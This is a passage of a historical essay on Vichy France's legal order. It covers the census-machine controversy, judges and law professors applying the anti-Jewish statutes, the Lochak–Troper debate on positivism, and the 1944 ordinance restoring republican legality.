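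The statistics magazine Significance, however, reports that Carmille himself proposed a national census that would mark Jews with a hole in column 11, and that he offered to process the 1941 censuses of Jews in both zones. On this account, nobody forced the task on him. Suspicious historians take these offers at face value. His defenders can argue that they were cover, because he needed Vichy's trust to hide a mobilisation file from the Germans, and he had to get hold of the census forms if he meant to suppress them.

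The two stories of sabotage don't fit together very well either. La Jaune et la Rouge holds that the answers to question 11 were used only to exempt some young men who had declared themselves Jewish from the *Chantiers de jeunesse*, Vichy's compulsory youth camps. If so, somebody in the service was reading those answers and acting on them. Clerks might have worked from the paper forms while the machines skipped the column, but that is a guess, and it would give hacking a smaller role than it has in the popular version.

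The claim of deliberate delay has better support, because the results are so meagre. Three years for 110,000 forms is very slow on machines built for millions of cards. However, a new and overstretched office could also have been slow unintentionally. A lack of written proof would not rule out sabotage, since a competent saboteur would have given orders orally to avoid leaving a record.

The claim that the delay saved thousands of people is hard to defend, because Carmille may have denied the persecutors a faster method, but they already had slower ones that worked. The July 1942 round-up in Paris relied on Tulard's hand-sorted cards. On 26 August French police arrested thousands of foreign Jews across the southern zone, where Carmille's machines were, without using his tables. Jews there had made their declarations to the prefects, who could draw up their own lists. The Commission could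 also consult other statisticians. An inventory at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists letters from the spring of 1941 in which the head of France's older statistics office discussed the number of Jews in the country with the Commission's chief.

He undoubtedly resisted, but his resistance is not evidence about column 11. He worked with an intelligence network and kept the army's secret. The Germans arrested him for this in Lyon in February 1944 and deported him to Dachau, where he died in January 1945.

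Carmille did not control how Vichy used what he had built. On 4 September 1942 Laval's government passed the law that led to compulsory labour in Germany. Vichy had already obliged people to report each change of address, and it now drew the statistics service into the search for workers. Carmille had wanted a file for locating every young Frenchman so that France could one day call them up against Germany, but the same file could help the authorities find them for German factories.

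## Applying Vichy statutes as ordinary law: judges and law professors

French judges who stayed in office after July 1940 soon had to decide cases under statutes that Pétain had enacted without parliament. Existing doctrine gave them a reason not to ask whether he had the power to do so. Under the Third Republic, courts applied whatever parliament passed, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had confirmed in its *Arrighi* decision of November 1936 that it could not test a statute against higher principles. Judges extended this rule, which had protected an elected legislature from the courts, to Pétain, who legislated alone, and so decided cases without considering the doubts about his mandate.

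### The statutes on Jews as legal texts

The first statute on Jews, of 3 October 1940, defined who counted as Jewish and barred Jews from senior public office, the courts, teaching and the officer corps, and from running newspapers or making films. A second statute replaced it on 2 June 1941, extending the list to trades such as banking and advertising and adding the penalties that the first had lacked. Decrees then restricted Jews in one profession after another, from lawyers and doctors in the summer of 1941 to dentists and actors in June 1942. The ceiling for Jewish lawyers and doctors was 2 per cent. Lochak (1989), in *La doctrine sous Vichy ou les mésaventures du positivisme*, counted 28 laws and 19 decrees under the heading "Jews" in the index of the *Recueil Dalloz*, a standard law report, where in some years the heading came just before the one for racing mares.

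All these texts depended on the definition, and the first version was badly drafted. It covered anyone with three grandparents "of Jewish race", or with two if the person's spouse was Jewish. It gave no way of telling whether a grandparent was of Jewish race. It was also circular for a couple with two Jewish grandparents each, since each of them was Jewish only if the other was. The statute of June 1941 repaired both faults:

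| Jewish grandparents | Other facts | Status under the statute of June 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four | None needed | Jewish |
| Two | Spouse also had two | Jewish |
| Two | Belonged to the Jewish religion on 25 June 1940 or later | Jewish |
| Two | Spouse did not have two; Catholic or Protestant by 25 June 1940 | Not Jewish |
| Two | Spouse did not have two; no religion | Disputed in the courts |
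| One or none | None needed | Not Jewish |

A grandparent who had belonged to the Jewish religion now counted as being of Jewish race. The drafters wanted a racial category but had no test for race, so they had to use religion. The Nazi drafters had done the same in Germany for the same reason.

The statute accepted membership of another church as proof of not being Jewish, which a lifelong atheist with two Jewish grandparents and a non-Jewish spouse could not offer. In 1942 the appeal court at Aix and the criminal court at Bergerac held that the prosecutor had to show that the accused belonged to the Jewish religion, not merely that they had never joined another. Before the Conseil d'État, however, complainants had to disprove the administration's view if its presumptions looked sufficient, so the same atheist could be classed as Jewish in one court and not in another.

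Another dispute concerned a man whose paternal grandparents were Jewish, whose maternal grandmother was Catholic and whose maternal grandfather was unknown. The administration presumed that the unknown grandfather was Jewish. E.-H. Perreau, a retired Toulouse professor, objected that the grandson could rebut this only by identifying his grandfather, and that the civil code forbade inquiries into paternity outside marriage. His argument helped the grandson, but he based it entirely on family law and did not question why it should matter whether the grandfather was Jewish.

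### The Conseil d'État

The government consulted the Conseil d'État on the decrees that applied the two statutes, but not on the statutes themselves. Massot (2013), a retired section president of the Conseil who had searched its archives, describes its work as a court in *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles*. He found "the usual balance" between annulments and rejections in the complaints that individuals brought under the exclusion laws. Jean Marcou, whose 1984 thesis was among the first critical studies, counted 32 judgments on the anti-Jewish measures, 19 of them about the liquidation of Jewish property.

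The harshest decision that Massot cites is *Spazierman*, of 23 December 1942. A law of July 1940 let the government withdraw French nationality from naturalised citizens, and the Conseil extended this to their children on grounds that Massot calls very debatable. The law was not one of the statutes on Jews, but Bousquet had agreed in the summer of 1942 to hand over foreign Jews and spare French ones, so a Jewish family that lost its nationality also lost its best protection against deportation.

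In other decisions, including *Kaan* and *Michelson* in 1943, the Conseil narrowly interpreted the rules on proving that one did not belong to the Jewish religion, which favoured the complainants. Complainants still had to provide the proof, but judges could be more or less strict about what they accepted.

In *Ferrand*, of July 1943, the Conseil annulled a prefect's order that hotel guests state their religion on the registration form. The judgment added that the prefect could lawfully have asked guests whether they were Jewish, though lawyers long cited the case as a defence of freedom of conscience. Jean Carbonnier, then a professor at Poitiers and later one of France's leading civil lawyers, agreed with the judgment in his published note, arguing that the general question had troubled the great majority of travellers for nothing, when it was enough to ask each guest whether he was of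 Jewish race.

The boldest ruling was *Darmon*, of 21 January 1944. The governor-general of Algeria had limited the number of Jewish children in primary and secondary schools, and the Conseil annulled the quota because no statute had explicitly departed from the principle of equality. Vichy had lost control of Algeria more than a year earlier. By the same reasoning, the Conseil would have upheld the quota if Pétain had put it in a law. In both *Ferrand* and *Darmon* it stopped officials from going further than the legislation, without questioning the legislation itself. Baruch, the historian of the Vichy civil service, has suggested that by applying the exclusion laws coldly the Conseil left the government to face its own responsibility for them.

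### The special sections

In August 1941 Vichy asked judges to break the long-standing rule against retroactive criminal punishment. On 21 August a Communist shot dead a German naval cadet, Alfons Moser, at the Barbès metro station in Paris. The Germans threatened to execute hostages, and Vichy offered to have French courts condemn Communists instead. On 23 August the official gazette published a law against Communist and anarchist activity, which the government had backdated to 14 August to hide its connection with the killing.

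The law created special sections, attached to the appeal courts in the occupied zone and to the military courts in the south. They could impose any penalty, including death, without appeal and for acts committed before the law existed. Article 4 of the penal code had forbidden such retroactive punishment since 1810. Judges could cite this rule against the government, but it was only a statute, and under ordinary doctrine a later statute could override it.

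The Paris section met on 27 August. Its five members were career judges from the Paris courts, not party men. They sentenced André Bréchet, Émile Bastard and Abraham Trzebrucki to death. All three had already been in custody for Communist activity and had nothing to do with the shooting. They were guillotined the next morning. Within a week of the session, most of the judges' colleagues swore loyalty to Pétain.

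Vichy had led the Germans to expect six executions, but the judges refused to order them all. They sentenced the fourth defendant, the journalist Lucien Sampaix, to hard labour for life and postponed the other cases. Their refusal shows that judges had some discretion even in the special sections. But the regime bypassed them on 7 September by setting up a State Tribunal whose members the government chose itself, and the Germans shot Sampaix as a hostage in December. Bancaud's *Vichy et les traditions judiciaires* describes the regime as abusing law and justice rather than doing without them, and the special sections fit that description well.

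### The law reviews

Judges had to rule on the cases before them or resign, but many law professors wrote about the statutes without being obliged to. In December 1942 the Paris law faculty accepted a doctoral thesis by André Broc called *La qualification juive* ("Jewish status"). Broc consulted doctors on whether an examiner could tell a Jewish circumcision from a Muslim or a medical one, and concluded that this was impossible. Edmond Bertrand, a lecturer at Aix-Marseille, used bankruptcy law to decide which courts should supervise the seizure of Jewish businesses, because he thought both procedures removed traders who unbalanced the economy. Joseph Haennig, a Paris lawyer, recommended German judgments as a guide to the French definition of a Jew. This was the liberal position, because the German courts he cited required stronger proof that someone was Jewish than the Conseil d'État did.

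The longest of these studies, by Maurice Duverger, covered the whole civil service. Duverger, later one of France's best-known political scientists, was 23 and preparing for the examination that qualifies law professors. Roger Bonnard, the dean at Bordeaux, invited him to write on officials since the "Revolution of 1940" for the *Revue du droit public*, which Bonnard co-edited. In 1941 Bonnard told the review's readers that its science must take sides and that Pétain's wisdom was almost superhuman.

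Duverger's article ran to some 180 pages in two parts. He granted that the new exclusions from public posts were so numerous that people wondered whether equal access survived. He answered that it did, because legally "equality remains the principle and inequality the exception". He explained the exclusion of Jews in impersonal phrases, writing that "it was considered" that they lacked the political aptitude for office. He wrote that the cut-off date of 25 June 1940 had foiled Jews who converted after the armistice, and that the second statute had filled a gap by adding serious penalties. He expressed reservations about other rules, including the exclusion of women, but none about the rules on Jews.

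Duverger later sued two publications that attacked him over the article, the weekly *Minute* in the 1960s and the magazine *Actuel* in 1988, and won both cases for defamation. *Ecrire, se taire…* (Lochak, 1996) compares the courts' differing reasons. In 1968 the Paris appeal court treated the article as neutral commentary on a law that, like any law, needed explaining. Twenty years later the judges held that a purely technical commentary on a law stripping people of rights because of their race would be shocking. They could accept veiled criticism, or a reading that narrowed the law to help its victims, provided that the criticism was really there. Duverger wrote in 1983 that he could have refused Bonnard, and wondered whether pride had made him accept, since every textbook taught that scholars could influence the courts.

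### Lochak and Troper

Danièle Lochak, a professor of public law, examined these commentaries in a 1989 article. She argued that their neutral manner did the damage. By treating the statutes with the methods they used for public works or nationality, the professors turned persecution into a branch of law with its own specialists and controversies. Readers met "the Jew" and "the Aryan" as technical terms and lost sight of the people who were losing their livelihoods. A learned note on the burden of proof took the exclusion of Jews for granted, so it was less likely to provoke disagreement than an openly antisemitic pamphlet. Lochak did not accuse the writers of hating Jews. Most of them avoided abuse, and many favoured narrow readings of the statutes.

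Lochak connected this to legal positivism, the view that whether a rule is law depends on its source and not on its moral merit. Positivist scholars are supposed to describe the law without judging it morally. Lochak argued that this restraint misled people who may have disliked the laws into believing that they could discuss them innocently. She also relied on the Holocaust historian Raul Hilberg, who found that the victims had to be defined first, and that expropriation, concentration and killing followed. She claimed that the statutes of 1940 made the deportations possible, not that they already contained them.

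The legal theorist Michel Troper replied to Lochak in the same volume with *La doctrine et le positivisme*. He accepted most of the historical charge, agreeing that the professors had helped to legitimise the policy and that no one could escape moral judgment by pleading positivism. But he thought that Lochak was wrong to blame positivism, and that the professors had done harm by not being positivists.

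Troper distinguished three ways of studying law. The strict positivist, following the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, only reports which rules are in force. "Under the law in force, Jews are excluded from the civil service" is a true sentence for 1941, whether or not its author knows why the legislator made the rule. A realist predicts what judges will do, and studies values only as causes of their decisions. French professors instead tried to make the rules coherent, find the reasons behind them and tell judges how to decide cases that the text had not foreseen. To do that, they had to reason from the legislator's values, which made those values look respectable. Troper concluded that such work is prescriptive and therefore the opposite of positivism, whatever the professors called it.

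A scholar can describe a law without endorsing it, and can report that a statute is in force while condemning and fighting it.

Lochak (2006), in *Entre l'éthique du savant et les convictions du citoyen*, returned to the dispute and conceded some points. She denied having claimed that positivism made lawyers accept Vichy. Some well-known positivists, such as Marcel Waline and Jules Basdevant, had rejected the statutes, while believers in natural law such as Louis Le Fur had approved of them. In Germany, Nazi jurists had attacked positivism as a product of the "Jewish spirit". But she did not accept that merely describing the law was harmless. She suggested that even the sentence about the civil service may confirm that "the Jews" are a legal category.

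Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "positivism", which archival evidence cannot settle. If the word covers only Kelsen's strict programme, Troper is right almost by definition, because hardly anyone in the French law reviews was practising it. Perreau, for example, said he hoped to make the laws easier to apply, and Haennig pointed the courts towards an answer. Terracol (2016), in *La doctrine constitutionnelle du régime de Vichy*, found that the constitutional scholars he studied also wrote prescriptively.

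What the professors wrote on other subjects is the best evidence of whether a belief in neutrality kept them quiet. In 1942 Paul Coste-Floret, an opponent of the regime, denounced as immoral a Vichy law that let parents legitimise children born of adultery. Other writers praised the new limits on divorce. Legal writers were therefore not neutral about Vichy law in general, and something else must explain the silence on the statutes on Jews. It could have been fear, since attacking the race laws under occupation was more dangerous than attacking a family law, or it could have been indifference or agreement. One contributor to the *Recueil Sirey*, signing only with initials, did write in 1944 that the laws were the first great defeat of equality since the Revolution, but by then the risk may have looked smaller. Letters, diaries and the journals' dealings with the censor would help to separate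 these motives. A count of all the law professors, by their stated theory and by what they published, would be better evidence than a few famous names on each side.

Lochak's central claim is about how the commentaries affected their readers, but almost all her evidence comes from the commentaries' writers. She noticed that Perreau wrote "Jew" with a capital letter in 1941 and presented Jewish immigrants as victims of harsh laws abroad. A year later he had dropped the capital and was explaining why it was natural to keep Jews out of business. This shows that Perreau, or his editor, was getting used to the laws. To show an effect on readers, a historian would have to look for the commentaries' influence in judgments and ministry files, and see whether those who relied on them applied the statutes more willingly. The result could contradict Lochak's claim, since courts that quoted a professor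 on the burden of proof may have acquitted people whom they would otherwise have convicted. Lochak regards this practical help to victims as the most serious objection to her case.

Several people argued that jurists could have kept silent about Vichy's laws and that this would have been better. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a law professor in the Resistance, left Vichy's constitutional acts out of his lectures and was indignant at colleagues who calmly explained the statute on Jews. Richard Weisberg, an American scholar of law and literature, praised silence as an eloquent refusal to make matters worse. A professor who kept silent lost little more than a publication, but a judge had to give up his post to do so, and nobody would then have annulled the hotel forms.

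### What the Conseil d'État kept by staying

According to Massot, the Conseil did not want to risk its survival by opposing texts that it recognised as laws. During the occupation, however, its judges began to hold the administration to unwritten principles. In 1942 they required officials to examine each case individually before purging a civil servant, and in May 1944 they required a hearing before the authorities took away a woman's permit to run a newspaper kiosk. The Conseil survived, and after the war these principles grew into the "general principles of law", which it used to limit several governments. In 1950 it even used one to get round a surviving Vichy statute.

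The Conseil also continued to think well of its conduct under Vichy. After the Liberation, a purge removed 17 of its roughly 120 members, mostly for posts they had held in the Vichy government, but the Conseil later annulled most of these sanctions. René Cassin, who had argued in 1940 that Vichy's constitution was void, became its head and praised his predecessor for annulling Vichy decisions under German occupation. In 1947 Tony Bouffandeau, one of its senior judges, argued in an article that the Conseil had treated the regime's laws as exceptions and read them narrowly. Massot found this account still accepted when he joined the Conseil in 1963. Academic critics undermined it in the 1980s, and in 1990 Massot concluded from the archives that the Conseil had compromised itself.

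The first to suffer were the Conseil d'État's own members. When the regime expelled the Jews and Freemasons among them, none of those who stayed protested publicly. Jacques Helbronner, who had argued major cases there as a government commissioner before the First World War, died in Auschwitz. The Conseil also did not use every means it had. Massot points out that in calmer times it had sometimes been willing to stretch a statute a long way to reach the result it wanted. On 22 March 1944, eleven weeks before the Normandy landings, it reaffirmed in *Vincent* that it was bound by the law.

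## Annulling a regime's law: the ordinance of 9 August 1944

In the spring of 1944 the Conseil d'État in Paris was still treating Pétain's statutes as binding, while de Gaulle's lawyers in Algiers were preparing to declare all of them void. The Algiers lawyers held that Vichy had never had the power to legislate. If so, the law of June 1940 had applied in France all along, and everyone who followed Vichy's rules on rents, pensions, hospitals and companies had followed rules that were not law. People had signed leases, drawn benefits and gone to prison under Vichy's rules. The lawyers had to avoid undoing all of this at once while still denying that Vichy had made law.

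### Void unless listed

The work began in London, in the legislation commission that René Cassin chaired for de Gaulle's French National Committee. Its members agreed that Vichy's texts were void in principle, but they also wanted to avoid disorder. Le Crom, who reconstructed the drafting from the archives, quotes minutes of February 1943 in which they adopted a system of "extreme flexibility" with four categories:

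- texts that were void
- texts whose effects they would validate
- texts they would keep because of local conditions
- texts they would keep because these improved on the earlier law

The last category already appears in Free French minutes from early 1943, when Vichy was still in office. Cassin had argued in print that the regime's constitution was void, but his commission was planning to keep what the regime had done well. These positions are compatible because a restored government can adopt a sensible rule on its own authority, whoever first wrote it.

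The commission applied these categories in the ordinances for Réunion, on 2 March 1943, and Madagascar, on 20 April. Under both, every Vichy text was void unless the ordinance listed it as an exception. The Algiers Committee followed the same model for French Somaliland in September 1943, French Guiana in January 1944, and Guadeloupe and Martinique in July. It did so again for Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, off Newfoundland, on 4 August 1944, five days before the mainland ordinance.

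### Giraud's deadline

In North Africa, Giraud chose the opposite method. Straight after declaring Vichy's legislation void on 14 March 1943, he issued a second text that would validate any Vichy law not repealed within three months. A law that both Cassin's drafters and Giraud's staff overlooked was therefore void in Réunion but valid in Algeria by about the middle of June.

Le Crom thinks this manoeuvre was the main reason for the seven bodies of law that Cassin counted in Algeria and wanted to avoid on the mainland. They came from:

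- the Republic, up to 1940
- Vichy
- Admiral Darlan
- Giraud, before his ordinance of March 1943
- Giraud, between that ordinance and the creation of the Algiers Committee
- the Algiers Committee, later the Provisional Government
- Free France

Le Crom counts the Committee and the Provisional Government separately, for a total of eight, but they were one body under two names. An Algiers judge deciding whether a tenancy rule applied had to find out who had issued it and when. He then had to check whether a later authority had ended it, or whether it had become valid because Giraud's deadline had passed.

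### Cassin against de Menthon

Cassin had less political power in Algiers than in London. De Gaulle did not make him a commissioner, as the Committee called its ministers, and the justice portfolio went to Jules Abadie, a physician from Giraud's camp. On 6 August 1943 Cassin became president of a new Comité juridique (legal committee). *Restoring the Republican legal order* (Winter and Prost, 2013) describes this as a move from political to administrative work. The Comité juridique took over the Conseil d'État's role of advising on draft legislation. According to *La suppléance*, its founding statement gave it the task of organising the abolition of Vichy's rules, with transitional exceptions for the needs of the war.

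The plan provided for ten members besides Cassin, but he had only seven, along with nine technical staff. His vice-president, Pierre Tissier, resigned at the end of 1943 after Cassin replaced two members who also had outside work, and the post stayed vacant until the Liberation. Tissier is much less famous than Cassin, but the Conseil d'État's *Rétablir la légalité républicaine* (2014), the programme of a conference for the ordinance's seventieth anniversary, names him with de Gaulle and Cassin as essential to creating the ordinance.

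In December 1943 de Gaulle gave instructions to sort Vichy's texts into groups to be annulled, validated or repealed. These did not settle what would happen to unsorted texts, and in February 1944 the Committee's secretariat admitted to him that the question was still open. The Consultative Assembly was also taking an interest. The Assemblée nationale's *Table alphabétique*, an index of the Assembly's papers, records that on 4 January Vincent Auriol, a Socialist former finance minister, proposed a resolution on restoring "republican legitimacy".

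François de Menthon, by then commissioner for justice, wanted to keep all of Vichy's legislation except what the government expressly annulled. Cassin wanted the rule used in the colonies, which annulled everything except what the government expressly kept. Menthon argued that this would take too much work.

Both rules worked best with a complete inventory. If the drafters overlooked a useful text under Cassin's rule, it would lapse without anyone having decided to end it, and the Republic's earlier rules would return. Overlooking Vichy's hospital law of December 1941, for instance, would have brought back the old rules reserving public hospitals for the poor. Under de Menthon's rule, courts would go on enforcing any bad law the drafters overlooked.

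The inventory was in a poor state. Vichy had issued some 16,800 laws and decrees by one count, and the Committee's departments lacked copies. In February 1944 the interior and information departments offered two complete sets of Vichy's official gazette to colleagues in an Algiers school and in the town centre. By mid-May only the departments with very few texts had sorted them into categories. The others, which had hundreds each, thought this impossible and proposed to list theirs by date.

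On 13 May Cassin estimated that the departments could finish reading the texts in four to six weeks and, with a serious effort, classify them. Two days later the Consultative Assembly's committee on legislation and reform of the state, which Cassin also chaired, discussed the question. He pointed out that the Free French had used his method in the colonies. André Hauriou, a law professor from the Resistance, replied that in the colonies "a minority of specialists" applied the law as the government's agents, whereas in mainland France every citizen had to know the law and apply it. He therefore preferred to keep Vichy's texts in force in practice, with exceptions. Le Crom thinks Hauriou's intervention was decisive.

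Hauriou had a good point about who would bear the uncertainty. A governor's staff could work from one list of surviving texts, but a notary in Limoges or a farmer with a lease would have had no such list in the week the Germans left, and the safest thing for both was to carry on as before. But he assumed that millions of colonial subjects did not need to know the law they lived under, and his argument did nothing for people whom a bad law was still harming.

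Cassin gave way to what he called the feeling of the majority, but insisted that they must never speak of definitive validation, because the French people would have the last word. The Normandy landings were three weeks away. Le Crom concludes that the reasons were practical, not political, since the men who made the choice had all resisted Vichy and the inventory could not be ready in time. Cassin had hoped to finish reading Vichy's texts several weeks before the date in August when the ordinance appeared, but his estimate was almost certainly too optimistic, because the government was still working through them in November 1945.

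### The date on which lawful government ended

The drafters also had to choose the date from which Vichy's acts were void. Tissier had won a vote in the London commission, over de Gaulle's objections, to spare the texts of the Bordeaux cabinet, which meant starting from 10 July 1940. In December 1943 de Gaulle asked the commissioners by letter to review the texts issued since that day, but the ordinance annulled everything issued after 16 June 1940.

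Choosing 16 June rather than 10 July as the starting date affected few laws, but it changed the reason for calling them void. The argument for 10 July was that Pétain had obtained his powers improperly, which could not justify starting from 16 June because his appointment that day was regular. According to Cartier (2026), in *El régimen francés de historicidad a través del prisma del derecho*, the Free French saw Pétain's intention to sign the armistice, expressed on 16 June, as itself a crime against national sovereignty that tainted everything his government did afterwards.

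Cartier notes that the ordinance thus also set aside the last month of the Third Republic. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Republic had never ceased to exist. If it still existed on 17 June, then Lebrun was its president and Pétain was his prime minister. The government could have annulled the acts by which the Bordeaux cabinet sought and carried out the armistice without voiding all its other decrees. The date of 16 June makes sense as a political judgement on the armistice, but Tissier had the better legal argument.

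### The ordinance, article by article

The Gouvernement provisoire de la République française issued the ordinance on 9 August 1944 and published it the next day with three tables attached. De Gaulle and de Menthon signed it. The Sénat counts more than 150 texts that the Free French prepared in London and Algiers for the return to republican government. It singles out two of them, this ordinance and the April 1944 ordinance that promised elections.

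In Article 1, the government declared that France was still a republic and that in law the Republic had "not ceased to exist". Cartier calls this statement performative and retroactive, meaning the government created a legal position by announcing it and dated it back to 1940. Lawyers call this a legal fiction because it deliberately sets the facts aside to reach a legal result.

The fiction still had practical effects in 2018, when the Conseil d'État had to decide whether papers de Gaulle wrote between December 1940 and December 1942, including telegrams, were public archives. The answer depended on who had lawfully exercised the powers of the French state in those years. According to *Une histoire de France par le Conseil d'État* (2018), the court gave the ordinance full effect and recognised only the institutions in exile as legal. Article 1 allowed the court to reach this answer even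 though Cartier describes the Free France of the earliest papers as plainly insurrectional, without money of its own or recognition equivalent to that of a government.

Article 2 declared void all constitutional, legislative and regulatory acts issued in mainland France after 16 June 1940, "under whatever name", together with the orders that carried them out. Its last sentence, on which the rest of the ordinance depends, required an express finding that an act was void.

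**Article 3.** The government made the first formal findings of nullity itself. They covered:

- the law of 10 July 1940 and all the constitutional acts
- acts that had created exceptional courts, such as the special sections
- acts that had imposed forced labour for the enemy
- acts on "secret societies", the regime's term for the Freemasons and similar groups
- acts that established or applied any discrimination against Jews
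- a decree of 16 July 1940 on the wording that makes a judgment or deed enforceable

Most of these findings describe a kind of act instead of naming a specific act, so the drafters, whose inventory was unfinished, could void statutes they had never seen. This removed much of the danger in de Menthon's method, at least for the regime's worst laws, but it left others to decide which acts fitted the description. The two statutes on Jews obviously did, but the law of July 1940 on withdrawing French nationality was harder to place because it had exposed Jewish families to deportation without being a law about Jews. The drafters took a practical approach to the decree on enforceable wording, letting creditors enforce judgments in Vichy's wording without having the republican formula added.

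Article 4 covered further texts, listed in two tables. Nullity was retroactive for the 39 texts in table I, undoing their past effects. The 80 in table II ended only for the future, which amounted to repeal, although the ordinance uses the word "nullity" for both tables. By leaving the past effects of the table II texts in place, the drafters were already departing from article 2, since an act that had never been law could not have had lawful effects.

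Articles 5 and 6 dealt with texts issued by de Gaulle's side. Those listed in table III took effect on the mainland at once. Other texts from the official gazettes of London and Algiers would apply there only once the government set a date for each, though people kept any rights they had already acquired under them.

Under Article 7, acts of the "de facto authority" at Vichy that the government had not expressly found void continued to apply provisionally. The government promised to make the remaining findings by further ordinances as soon as possible.

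Oddly, Articles 6 and 7 together left Vichy decrees that nobody had considered in force when the Allies liberated a town, while Free French ordinances applied there only if a text extended them to the mainland. In October 1943, for example, the Algiers Committee had annulled Vichy's law of October 1940 on women's employment and reinstated some of the staff who had lost their posts. A woman in Grenoble who had lost her job under that law could rely on the Committee's ordinance only if table III or a later text extended it.

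Article 8 retroactively validated the judgments of the exceptional courts, even though article 3 had voided the acts that created them and, by the logic of article 2, the courts had never existed. This suggests that the findings in article 3 applied retroactively, since otherwise the judgments would not have needed validating. The exception was for people convicted of acts that served the Liberation, whose convictions could be reviewed under an ordinance of 6 July 1943. For example, a man jailed by one of these courts for hiding a parachutist could have his conviction reviewed, but a man jailed for selling stolen ration cards would stay in prison.

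Article 9 also validated administrative acts made since 16 June 1940, retroactively and provisionally. Read alone, it would have covered an order dismissing a Jewish teacher, but article 3 voided acts that applied discrimination as well as those that established it. The word "apply" would have had little purpose if article 9 saved the individual dismissals.

**Articles 10 and 11.** The government dissolved eleven organisations, among them the Milice (Vichy's paramilitary police) and the main collaborationist parties. It put their property under a state office and made keeping them going punishable by one to five years in prison. The ordinance was to apply in each part of the mainland as the Allies freed it. A separate ordinance of 15 September covered the three departments that Germany had annexed in practice.

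### Void in principle, applied in practice

Marcel Waline, one of the positivist professors who had rejected the statutes on Jews, published a commentary on the ordinance in 1944. He called it a legislative tidal wave, but he also saw how little it changed for most laws. Because nullity required an express finding, he wrote, the practical situation was much the same as if the government had validated Vichy's legislation as a whole and reserved the right to repeal parts of it. One can see this by comparing how each method treated a Vichy text that nobody had listed:

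| Method | Where | A text that nobody had listed |
|---|---|---|
| Free French ordinances from 1943 | Overseas territories | Void |
| Giraud's texts of March 1943 | North Africa | Valid after three months |
| Cassin's proposal of May 1944 | Mainland | Void |
| De Menthon's proposal of May 1944 | Mainland | In force |
| Ordinance of 9 August 1944 | Mainland | Void in principle, but in force until the government found otherwise |

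In effect, article 2 adopted Cassin's principle and article 7 adopted de Menthon's method. Le Crom writes that the government adopted validation with exceptions while announcing the opposite.

In the statement accompanying the ordinance, the government argued that annulling everything would cause extreme and lasting confusion, and that overturning some settled situations would trouble the country more than confirming them. It added that the Republic would not have disowned some of Vichy's texts, and that many administrative acts had served only to keep public services running smoothly. According to the constitutional lawyer Louis Favoreu, cited by Le Crom, Germany, Italy and Spain also left the old legislation in force after their dictatorships and let their courts check it gradually against the new constitution. In Italy this took the Constitutional Court about twenty years.

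France differed mainly in how it described what it was doing. In October 1944 a French judge could apply an unlisted Vichy statute to a tenant or a trader while the government maintained that the statute had never been law. Judges who had never asked whether Pétain had the power to legislate were now officially told that he had not, but that they must go on applying most of his statutes. The Conseil d'État's *Le droit, outil de légitimation ou garde-fou* treats the requirement of an express finding of nullity as a sign that the continuity of the state under Vichy had been more than apparent. The same officials and administrative court had worked throughout.

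Still, Waline's "much the same" allows for some differences. De Gaulle's claim to have held the Republic's powers in trust and the state's later refusal to answer for what Vichy had done both depended on the nullity. Because the surviving texts applied only provisionally, a later government or assembly could still void them retroactively, and nobody could claim that the Republic had approved them. Their provisional status would matter only if someone reviewed them.

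### The supplementary ordinances

The Comité juridique was largely responsible for the review. It moved to Paris with Cassin, who also became head of the Conseil d'État. Between the Liberation and 30 June 1945 the committee examined 775 draft ordinances and decrees, many of them on urgent matters unrelated to Vichy's texts. Nearly all its members had other jobs, and Cassin complained that the staff were exhausted and that ministries marked drafts as urgent without good reason. In the summer of 1945 he had the committee merged into the Conseil d'État.

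The first lists also contained mistakes. The ordinance of August 1944 annulled the texts on the CNRS, the national scientific research centre, and on 12 October the government had to restore them provisionally so that the centre could keep working.

The government issued five supplementary ordinances, on 11 October and 8 December 1944 and on 31 March, 6 June and 2 November 1945. Each listed more Vichy texts as void, with or without retroactive effect, and left the rest provisionally in force. Algeria, whose complicated laws had worried Cassin, got its own text only on 9 August 1946, two years after the mainland.

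The justice ministry had its own commission on Vichy's legislation, under the prosecutor André Mornet, and was well ahead of the other ministries in sorting texts by subject. Its ordinance of 3 May 1945 listed texts to annul or repeal and texts to validate, and another, of 9 October, expressly validated 45 laws, 96 decrees and 25 orders. For those texts the government gave the definite answer that de Gaulle had asked for in December 1943.

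Nine days later Cassin wrote to de Gaulle in alarm. He had learned overnight that the justice minister, Pierre-Henri Teitgen, was about to push through the fifth supplementary ordinance with an article validating every Vichy law that the government had not yet annulled. Teitgen was the professor who had left Vichy's constitutional acts out of his lectures during the occupation. Cassin objected that serious problems remained in the law of persons and in military law, and that Vichy had never published many of its laws in the official gazette. The article would therefore have validated laws that the public could not read.

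He also raised a constitutional objection. The country was to elect a constituent assembly three days later. If the government irrevocably validated the remaining laws before the assembly met, people would say that de Gaulle had broken his word and deprived it of any control over what Vichy had enacted since June 1940. This was the condition on which Cassin had given way in May 1944. He did not object to keeping Vichy's laws as such, and told de Gaulle that once validation was legitimate, there were other ways to do it "without noise".

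The ordinance of 2 November contained no general validation. The timing suggests that the letter was the reason, but Le Crom does not establish this. Cassin had protected the assembly's right to decide, but nobody was obliged to use it. Article 7 set no date for the review to end, so texts that neither the government nor parliament dealt with continued to apply provisionally, with no time limit. In the 1990s a member of parliament, Bruno Bourg-Broc, asked the prime minister for a list of the Vichy acts that had survived without a formal finding of nullity. The official answer, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 448*, began with the principle that they were void.

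## Sorting the statutes: void, repealed or kept

The most careful count of what became of Vichy's texts is by Le Crom, who went through the ordinance of August 1944 and the five supplementary ordinances, the last of them dated 2 November 1945. These are the texts the government listed in them:

| Type of text | Void, with past effects undone | Ended for the future only |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 144 | 185 |
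| Decrees | 27 | 76 |
| Ministerial orders | 2 | 24 |

The 432 laws and decrees in the table make up less than 3 per cent of the 16,786 that Vichy issued, a total that Le Crom takes, with some caution, from a news magazine. That percentage is a poor guide to how much of Vichy's law the Republic removed. The table omits everything that article 3 of the 1944 ordinance voided by description rather than by name, including the regime's worst laws. It also omits the implementing decrees that usually lapsed with a listed law. Parliament continued to annul texts one at a time, such as two laws on the navy in 1947 and the laws on rented housing and business premises in 1948. However, the government revived some texts it had just annulled, and many ordinances kept part of a Vichy law and ended the rest.

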